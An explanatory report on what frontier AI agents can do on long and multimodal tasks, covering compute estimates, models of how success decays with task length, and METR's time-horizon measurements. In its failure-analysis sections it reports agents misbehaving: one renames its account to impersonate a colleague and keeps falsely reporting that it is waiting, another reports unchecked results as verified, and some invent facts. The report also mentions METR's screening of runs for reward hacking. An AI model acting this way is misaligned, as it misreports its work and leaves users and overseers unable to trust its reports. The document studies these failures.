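# What frontier AI models can do on long and multimodal tasks, and how much compute further progress needs

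## What long-horizon and multimodal tasks are, and what compute means

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Most grew out of language models, which predict the next piece of a text. Developers have since trained them to write software, interpret images and operate other programs. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released.

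It is not always clear whether a model counts as released, because companies give different users different versions. Google gave one version of Gemini 4, Argon, to a small group of cybersecurity partners at the end of September (Mills, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, 2026). Consumers got a different version, Carbon, on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations must apply for Mythos.

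Arguments about frontier AI models tend to be about how long and varied a task they can complete, and how much computation it takes to improve them. This section defines the terms needed to discuss both.

### The length of a task

A long-horizon task is one whose result depends on many connected steps, so whoever does it has to keep track of the state of the work and fix errors along the way. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes that state as the requirements still to satisfy, plus the actions completed, the files or other products made, and the facts discovered so far. The definition doesn't specify a number of steps or hours.

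*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorded run in a simulated software company. The AI had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where a code repository was, copy it and start a server. Instead, it renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 98 actions and 22 minutes with nothing copied. Only two of those actions, renaming the account and sending the message, changed anything in the outside world. Whether this was a long task depends on what one counts, and people routinely mix up four different counts.

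The most obvious measure of a task's length is the number of steps. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions it requires, regardless of which system attempts it. A log, however, records the steps taken in a particular run. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a high step count may only reflect the AI's mistakes. Step counts are also hard to compare across fields. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) notes that systems controlling a body can break down after a handful of actions, while systems browsing the web cope well with the same number.

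Running time is the time that passes between the start and end of a task. It depends as much on the hardware's speed and the set-up as on the task itself. Some tests limit it; RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, allows up to eight hours.

Tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that a model reads and writes. A run costs more when it uses more tokens, but the number of tokens is a poor measure of its difficulty. In Vending-Bench, where the AI manages a simulated vending business, a run takes more than 20 million tokens even though each decision is simple.

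The remaining measure is the time a human expert would need. The research organisation METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this time measures how demanding a task is, not how long the AI works on it. The AI is usually several times faster than the human experts on tasks it completes. METR uses the human times to derive a model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which it predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50 or 80 per cent.

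Human time is the most useful of the four for comparing tasks within a field, because an inefficient run does not increase it. METR's professionals are new to each task, so a "two-hour task" takes two hours for a new hire or a freelance contractor, and an employee who already knows the project might finish much sooner. The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. METR does not treat a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could split them up and finish in an hour. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they already tried.

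A model's context window is the amount of text it can attend to at once, while long-term memory is the ability to retain information from one step or session to the next. Chen and colleagues distinguish both from the length of the task. Software can help a model with a short window complete a long task by summarising as the task proceeds, though this risks losing details that matter later. A system with a very large window may still retain nothing between sessions.

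### Agents and scaffolds

A model on its own only turns input into output. To do a long task, it has to act, observe the result and act again. A model working in this loop is called an agent.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a manual page for programmers, has a small example. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file of program code. In the first turn the model requests a command that runs the tests, and the software around it executes the command and returns the output, which shows three failures. The model next asks to read the faulty file and the file of tests. With both texts in front of it, it requests an edit and a second run of the tests, and this time all three pass. In the fourth turn the model requests no tool and just writes a sentence reporting the repair. The absence of a tool request ends the loop. (Even this tiny job has no single step count. It took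 four turns, or five tool calls if each file read counts as one, or a single change to the program.)

The model did all of this by writing requests that other software carried out. That software is the scaffold, which many authors call a harness. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) lists its parts as the loop, the tools, context management and the guardrails. According to *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), the scaffold gives the model the task, the latest observations and whatever it has retained from earlier steps. It then carries out the action the model proposes and adds the result to the material for the next decision.

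A result on a long task always depends on both the model and its scaffold, and it is often hard to tell which was responsible. In the example above, a limit of two tool-using turns would have stopped the agent just before it made the edit, and the attempt would have been recorded as a failure. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold. METR therefore tries out scaffolds on a small practice set before it measures a model. The best scaffold also changes over time, because designers build in assumptions about what the model cannot do alone, and Anthropic warns that these assumptions become outdated as models improve.

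A person or program also has to decide whether the task is done. This is easy with the failing tests, which a computer can rerun in seconds. Researchers call a task verifiable if it has a quick automatic check like this. Xu and colleagues give another example, AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks in which sending a message counts as complete only if the intended message appears in the phone's message database. No such test exists for a slide presentation, so one benchmark has another model grade it against a checklist. That check is less rigorous, and much ordinary work is like the presentation in having no automatic test.

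### Multimodal tasks

A multimodal task needs input or output other than text. Program code counts as text here, so the repair job above is not multimodal.

The term "multimodal" covers tasks with very different inputs and outputs. Reading a chart means turning an image into text, while making a film clip from a description means turning text into video. An agent that operates a computer through its screen receives pictures of the screen and returns clicks and keystrokes, and a robot controller receives camera images and returns movements. Skill at one of these tasks does not guarantee skill at another, and companies often build separate systems for them. Google DeepMind's catalogue, *Gemini*, has different entries for images, audio, video, music, interactive worlds and robotics, alongside a model for making "anything from anything".

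A task can be multimodal but short, such as describing a photograph, or long but text-only, such as rewriting a large program. Tasks that involve using a computer screen or controlling a robot can be both long and multimodal. The agent follows the same loop as in the repair job, but it gets back an image instead of a list of failed tests and has to work out from the image whether its last action did what it should have.

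### Where the compute goes

Compute is the amount of calculation a job takes. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Developers use it in three places.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to reduce the error. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference means running the finished model, with its parameters fixed, each time somebody uses it.

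Training compute covers pretraining and reinforcement learning, and inference compute covers the rest. The two overlap because a model in reinforcement learning has to generate attempts for grading, which is the same kind of calculation as inference. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, adds that models such as OpenAI's o1 give better answers when they reason longer during use. A developer can therefore improve capability with inference compute as well as training compute, so what a model can do depends less closely on the size of its pretraining run than it used to.

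For training there is a famous rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the 6 FLOP per parameter per token that training takes. For each token, the forward pass multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter to calculate how the error would change with each parameter. It takes 2 more to calculate how the error depends on each layer's inputs, so that the pass can continue to the layer before. Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

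The calculation counts only "active" parameters, the ones a model uses on a given token, because some models use a design called mixture of experts. In this design, each token passes through only a few of the network's many blocks, so the model can have far more parameters than it uses on any one token.

Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

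The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and it places extra duties on the model's provider. This model's training compute is well above that threshold.

One can check such a figure by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed they reach and the running time. Erben and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed near 10^15 FLOP per second and usually reaches 20 to 60 per cent of it. Meta used 16,384 of these chips to train Llama 3.1 405B. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the same cluster would take about 64 days to perform 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which fits the two to four months that large training runs usually take.

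The rule leaves out attention, the part of the network that relates each token to the others in the text. Attention needs more compute per token as the text gets longer. By the textbook's calculation, it needs as much compute as the rest of the network only at around 64,000 tokens for a large model of typical shape, and most training texts are shorter. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the simple rule's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6 per cent.

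Secrecy is a much bigger source of error. Companies seldom publish the parameter and token counts of their best models, so outsiders have to guess at the training compute. The research group Epoch AI keeps a database of these estimates, and its *Estimation* sorts them by how far off they might be: a factor of 3 for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" and about 31 for "speculative". Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is classed as speculative because it rests on second-hand reports. Quoting a closed model's training compute to two significant figures therefore probably overstates how precisely it is known.

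The example model uses 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token during inference, so an agent run of 20 million tokens would take 8 × 10^18 FLOP if the model processed each token once. Training the model took as much compute as 4.5 million such runs, which total 90 trillion tokens. Attention over long contexts would increase the compute needed for inference.

### One scale for many tests

Estimating how compute affects capability requires a numerical measure of capability. Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that relate compute to a model's error in predicting text, but that error is only an indirect measure of the ability to finish a job. Single benchmarks are also limited because they saturate, meaning that the best models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them.

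The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is an attempt to get round this. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and the method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The idea is borrowed from school examinations, where pupils who sat different papers still need comparable marks. Each model gets a capability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty on the same scale and a slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* links them like this:

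expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent, and a more capable model should score higher. The slope sets how quickly the score rises around that point. Because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, a statistical fit can estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. This can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI sets the units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

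An ECI score therefore measures a model's position relative to two older models. The scale has no natural zero, so a model that scores 160 is not necessarily a seventh better than one that scores 140. The fit uses only benchmark scores, so it does not capture any ability that the 41 benchmarks miss. Anthropic keeps its own version, AECI.

The remaining questions are what these models can do on long and multimodal tasks, and how much compute further gains would need.

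## Why success falls as tasks get longer

The simplest model of a long task is a chain of steps. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent of one another, and a single mistake ruins the job. The chance of completing n steps is then:

chance of success = p^n

A model that gets 99 per cent of its steps right will complete a 100-step task only 37 per cent of the time. If p is the probability of getting each step right and n is the number of steps, the chance of completing the task is p^n. This chance falls to one half when n = ln(0.5) / ln(p), which is about 69 steps for this model.

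| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Length at which success is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

A model that makes a tenth as many errors per step can complete tasks ten times as long. Improving accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent achieves this, but adds less than one percentage point to the score on a test of short questions. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that ever smaller gains per step are enough to keep doubling the length of task a model can complete, so small gains on short tests are not a sign that progress is running out.

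### Carrying out a plan

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether models can carry out a long task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

The first experiments tested Qwen3 and Gemma3, two families of open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn, but larger models stayed accurate for more turns. Within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was getting the whole task right less than half the time.

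Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which the formula does not account for. To find out why, the researchers made up histories in which they controlled the share of the model's earlier answers that were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone reduced it somewhat. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of mistakes probably continues with another mistake. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, lost little accuracy from length alone, but their own past errors still made them less accurate.

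Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Frontier models now normally reason before answering, so the problem probably matters less than it did in 2025.

Reasoning also helped when a model received many words at once. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers in a single turn. With it, GPT-5 added 2,176 at 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the simple formula held, GPT-5 would make about one error in 10,000 additions and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540. Real tasks require choosing among many possible actions, so Sinha and colleagues regard success on their test as necessary but not sufficient for long work.

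### The half-life model

The formula needs somebody to decide what counts as a step. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids this by using human working time. In his model, an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of work that the task would take a person. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate, and a constant hazard gives the same curve as radioactive decay:

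chance of success = 0.5^(t / h)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the agent's half-life, which is the same as its 50 per cent time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-day task has a 25 per cent chance of completing a two-day task.

In this model, an agent is highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than its half-life. The 80 per cent horizon is about a third of the half-life, the 90 per cent horizon about a seventh, and the 99 per cent horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a half-life of ten hours would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of about nine minutes or less.

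The constant-hazard model assumes that every part of the task has to succeed, that equal amounts of human time carry equal risk, and that the risk doesn't depend on how far the agent has already got. It fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve, which Ord took as indirect evidence that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard would imply about 6 per cent at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20 per cent. They may have been better at correcting their mistakes, although Ord points out that pooling people of different ability would produce a similar curve.

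Ord gave up the constant hazard in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve:

chance of success = e^(−(t / λ)^k)

The parameter λ sets the overall length scale, and k sets how the hazard changes during a task. A k of 1 gives the half-life model, and a lower k means the hazard declines as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was around 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, an agent's chance of success at twice its 50 per cent horizon is 35 per cent, compared with 25 per cent under the half-life model. But its chance of success on short tasks is lower than under that model, and the agent with a ten-hour horizon would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of about half a minute. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99 per cent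 horizon twenty times as long, so nobody really knows how long a task agents can do with 99 per cent reliability.

The curve can't show that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of four hours and the other half are harder, with a half-life of 15 minutes. The average success rate is 45 per cent on one-hour tasks and 36 per cent on two-hour tasks. Given the one-hour rate, a constant hazard would give only 20 per cent on two-hour tasks, so the hazard appears to decline even though it is constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no curve of this kind, however precisely measured, can rule out a hazard that rises during a task.

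### When the same step gets harder

Both models also assume that a step is equally hard whether the task ends soon afterwards or continues for hours. Zhao tested this with chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplies the previous result by one number and adds another. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, attempted each of 100 chains eight times at 24 steps and eight times at 48. The short version of each chain was the first half of the long one.

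The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to 48 steps. In a follow-up experiment, most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added just 144 tokens. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the gap between the 48-step and 96-step versions was about 31 percentage points, and the lists accounted for roughly half of it. These are small models working on one kind of puzzle, but the results show that p can depend on n.

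Success falls more steeply for agents. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* introduces HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks in a controlled way, either by inserting extra steps that the agent cannot skip, such as a permission check before a change to a file, or by joining several short tasks into one. The study covers over 3,100 runs of GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on more than 700 tasks involving web browsing, operating-system commands, databases and a simulated robot with two arms. Success dropped sharply beyond a certain length in all four areas, but the drop came at much shorter lengths for web and robot tasks than for the other two.

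On the robot tasks, GPT-5-mini succeeded 93 per cent of the time at the shortest length, then 41, 26 and 7 per cent as the tasks grew longer. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 96 per cent to 26, 11 and 4 per cent. If GPT-5-mini had kept making errors at the same rate as on the shortest tasks, its success would have fallen to 41 per cent only when the tasks required almost twelve times as much work, but the benchmark had added only a few manipulations.

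The robot figures are all multiples of 1/27, so each one probably comes from only nine tasks run three times. A more important limitation is that the model had to write its whole plan in advance and never saw what the robot did, so it could not correct mistakes. The designers built the web and operating-system tasks from short tasks that GPT-5-mini had already solved, which makes performance at the shortest length look better than it would on a random selection. Both models are also well behind the frontier of late 2026.

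### Errors that stay and errors that get repaired

In the p^n formula, any mistake fails the whole task, but an agent that notices a mistake can often undo it. If it repairs a share r of its errors, its effective error rate per step falls from (1 − p) to (1 − p)(1 − r). An agent that is 99 per cent accurate and repairs nine errors in ten therefore does as well as one that is 99.9 per cent accurate and repairs none. Those repairs raise the task length at which it succeeds half the time from 69 steps to 693.

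Some errors can't be repaired. In one HORIZON example, a database agent deletes the backup before it has finished copying the data. If a tenth of an agent's errors can't be repaired, repairing all the others would let it complete tasks only ten times as long. Restoring the agent to an earlier state may not help, because that doesn't undo sent messages or completed payments. Wang and colleagues warn that a restored agent may make the same payment again.

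Agents also have to catch their errors early enough to repair them. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 runs of coding agents, built from seven models and three scaffolds, on command-line tasks. Human annotators, working from a draft by Claude, marked three moments in each of the 1,184 failed runs. By step 7, half of these runs had already made the error that led to their failure. They had become unrecoverable by around step 12, but the first visible sign of trouble came only at around step 16. "Unrecoverable" here means that the agent did not recover afterwards, not that recovery was impossible. Still, an agent that waits for a visible failure before checking its work will often be too late to repair it.

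Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, not counting the "Alex Turner" example. Most of the runs involved questions that require web research. The original error typically occurred 18 per cent of the way through the run. Failing agents often repeat the same steps until they hit a limit, which lengthens the run and makes the error look earlier. The most common errors were wrong decisions made despite adequate information (42 per cent) and invented facts or results (26 per cent).

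In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven runs. In 41 they received it but never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents did respond to trouble in 34 runs, usually by trying again or changing the plan, but no response fully removed the original error.

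That last result is less surprising than it sounds, because the study included only failed runs. It therefore left out any agent that repaired its error and succeeded, and Zhao and colleagues did find such recoveries among coding agents. An AI model, Claude, labelled the runs, and no person has systematically checked its labels. Where people had already labelled the decisive mistake, Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 59 per cent of cases.

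Some failures came from the surrounding software rather than the agent's decisions. The model provider's content filter crashed 26 of one system's 58 runs, and in 25 of those the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

### What helps, and how far

A longer context window lets an agent keep more of its history, but the model may not use that history. In one HORIZON example, a shopping agent was told to buy only new items. After a long series of pages, it put a refurbished item in the basket, although the instruction was still in its context. In Zhao's arithmetic experiment, extra text also hurt performance, even though there was much less of it than any modern context window can hold.

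The opposite approach is to clear the history and keep short notes. For models that don't reason first, Sinha and colleagues found that deleting old turns reduced the influence of past mistakes. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a chain as a fresh task, starting from the correct middle value, errors fell back to about the level of a short task. But it is hard to know whether the middle value is correct, and notes can preserve mistakes. In 74 of Wang and colleagues' 95 runs, the agents stored wrong information and used it again. They judged that the most direct remedy in 20 of the runs would have been a rule against storing any claim without a source.

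Asking the model to check its own answers helps only to a limited extent. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, it did not fully remove the effect of past errors, and Chen and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that self-correction is unreliable without outside feedback. A separate judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored looks more promising. Wang and colleagues estimate that such a judge could have caught the problem in 74 per cent of their runs, but they have not rerun the agents to test this.

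Splitting a task into tiny steps and checking each one has produced the most dramatic results. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER and tested it on the Towers of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. MAKER solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, without an error. In earlier tests, reasoning models working alone had failed almost every time beyond five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves.

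MAKER uses a new model call for every move. Each call receives the strategy, the present position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The system asks repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, then:

chance that the step is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

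For GPT-4.1-mini, the small model Meyerson and colleagues used, p was roughly 99.9 per cent on a single move. At that rate, a million moves without voting would contain about a thousand errors. Requiring a lead of two votes reduces that to about one error, which leaves only a 35 per cent chance of a perfect run. A lead of three reduces errors to about one per billion moves and raises the chance to 99.9 per cent. The team used a lead of three, and the system solved the puzzle without an error. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, though every move needs at least three model calls.

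Voting works only if the calls do not all make the same mistake. In a trial on 10,000 sampled moves, two separate runs never got the same move wrong. Some moves in the full run were harder for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The system also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these were signs of faulty reasoning. Discarding these answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

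The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the researchers supplied the strategy, each move has exactly one right answer under that strategy, and the current position contains everything needed to choose the next move. Much real work lacks all three properties. In 56 of Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, which voting on how to carry out each step would probably not have fixed. Meyerson and colleagues have also tried using votes to choose how to divide up a problem, but they report only preliminary results, on multiplying large numbers.

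## Time horizons: how they are estimated and what they show

AI agents succeed less often on longer tasks. METR summarizes this decline with a single number, the time horizon, which is the length of task at which an agent should succeed half the time. METR plots these numbers against the models' release dates in what is probably the most widely shared chart of AI progress. Transformer's critique *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project's forecasters have called the chart "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". People who post the chart often imply that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Whether the chart supports such a claim depends on how METR estimates the time horizons and on a surprisingly small set of long tasks.

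### From tasks to a curve

METR introduced the time horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). According to METR's summary of the paper, agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skill or knowledge needed for any single step. If that is right, a task's length should be a good predictor of whether an agent can do it, and METR found that the time human experts took was a strong predictor.

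To estimate time horizons, METR first chooses a set of tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1*, the version it released in January 2026, uses 228 tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lists 66 short software tasks, 157 tasks from a collection called HCAST, and the 5 machine-learning research tasks of RE-Bench. The 228 tasks take a person from about a second to at most 30 hours. Each is self-contained, and a computer can test whether it was completed successfully. METR keeps about 85 per cent of the tasks private, which makes it harder for developers to train models on them.

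METR then times human experts. Its contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. For the first paper, METR paid them extra for speed or success. Attempts failed when contractors gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours, according to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, a blog post on the paper.

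The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it, leaving out failed attempts. If two people took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Using the geometric mean stops one very slow person from dominating the result. If nobody completed a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take, sometimes after consulting an expert.

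Next, the agent attempts every task several times. METR currently does six independent runs per task, each with a limit on tokens and time. This should take about a day, but the infrastructure breaks and some tasks need repairs, so a full evaluation usually takes METR at least a week or two.

Before using the scores, METR checks for reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task as intended. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores.

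That leaves a success rate for every task, and METR fits a curve through them:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the task's length in human time. The fit chooses h and β separately for each model, so as to make the observed successes and failures as probable as possible. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50 per cent horizon. The slope, β, sets how quickly success falls off around that point, because each doubling of the task's length divides the odds of success by 2^β. Plotted against the logarithm of human time, this is the S-shaped logistic curve that statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes. The 80 per cent horizon follows from the same two numbers:

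80 per cent horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 228 tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so 16 tasks from one family count as much as four unrelated ones. To get a confidence interval, METR randomly resamples the families, tasks and attempts many times and refits the curve each time.

### GPT-5 as a worked example

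OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. METR estimated its 50 per cent horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon at 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, LessWrong). The best earlier values were 1 hour 50 minutes at 50 per cent, for Grok 4, and 20 minutes at 80 per cent, for o3 and Claude Opus 4.

Those two numbers fix the whole curve. The 80 per cent horizon is 25/137, or 0.18, of the 50 per cent horizon, which gives a β of about 0.81. For an eight-hour task:

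chance of success = 1 / (1 + (480 / 137)^0.81) ≈ 26 per cent

Ord's half-life model, which assumes a constant hazard, gives 0.5^(480/137), or about 9 per cent, with the same 50 per cent point. The two models' estimates differ in the opposite direction for short tasks.

| Length of task for a human | METR's curve | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 74% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
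| 8 hours | 26% | 9% |
| 16 hours | 17% | 0.8% |

An estimate based only on the 50 per cent horizon could therefore be wrong by a factor of three for a day's work and about twenty for two days' work. Data on such long tasks were limited, because METR's suite at the time had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more.

A 50 per cent success rate at a given task length is an average, and the model's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which kinds of two-hour task GPT-5 can do will get much better than even odds on those, and running it again on the others mostly won't help.

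### The trend from 2019 to spring 2026

The first paper covered twelve models released between 2019 and 2025 and found that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled about every seven months. The endpoints are roughly consistent with this rate. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released six years later, had a horizon of 50 minutes. That is a 1,500-fold increase, or between ten and eleven doublings of just under seven months each.

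Kwa and colleagues also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a finite date, and both fitted worse than an exponential. METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. The early part of such a curve looks like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

Time Horizon 1.1 kept the method and changed the tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. It also moved to new software for running the tests, which made little difference. It then measured 14 of its 33 models again. These are some of the results in minutes, with METR's confidence intervals in brackets:

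| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Changing the set of tasks raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon by 55 per cent, though the model itself was the same. With the longer horizon, the constant-hazard estimate of its chance of completing an eight-hour task increases from 9 to 21 per cent, so the choice of tasks affected this estimate almost as much as the choice of curve.

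With the new task suite, time horizon estimates mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made the recent trend steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. Over the whole period from 2019 it stayed at about 196 days, though METR had to reuse the old estimates for models from before 2023. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things.

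The change of tasks can't explain all of the speed-up, since even the original suite gave a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024. On the new suite, the horizon grew from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months later. The horizon therefore doubled about every 3.7 months.

The long tasks were the weak point. METR more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, from 14 to 31, but it had human times for only 5 of them, one fewer than before. The lengths of the other 26 were estimates. The extra tasks still narrowed the intervals. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper bound fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

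The best models then began to exceed the range that the task suite could measure reliably. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50 per cent horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. METR says that the uncertainty is often a factor of two in each direction, which here would mean a range of 6 to 24 hours. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The suite had too few tasks that the best models failed. The journalist Timothy B. Lee had already suggested in April that the chart might soon be obsolete (*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026).

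A member of METR's staff had also expected this. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay from early 2026, argued that after ten more months of such progress it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks. It added that the author's colleagues might struggle to build similar tasks long enough to measure horizons through the end of the year.

### The update of November 2026

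METR published new tasks and results on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) focus on abilities relevant to whether AI can speed up AI research. They add in the rest of the title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, the new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the old suite.

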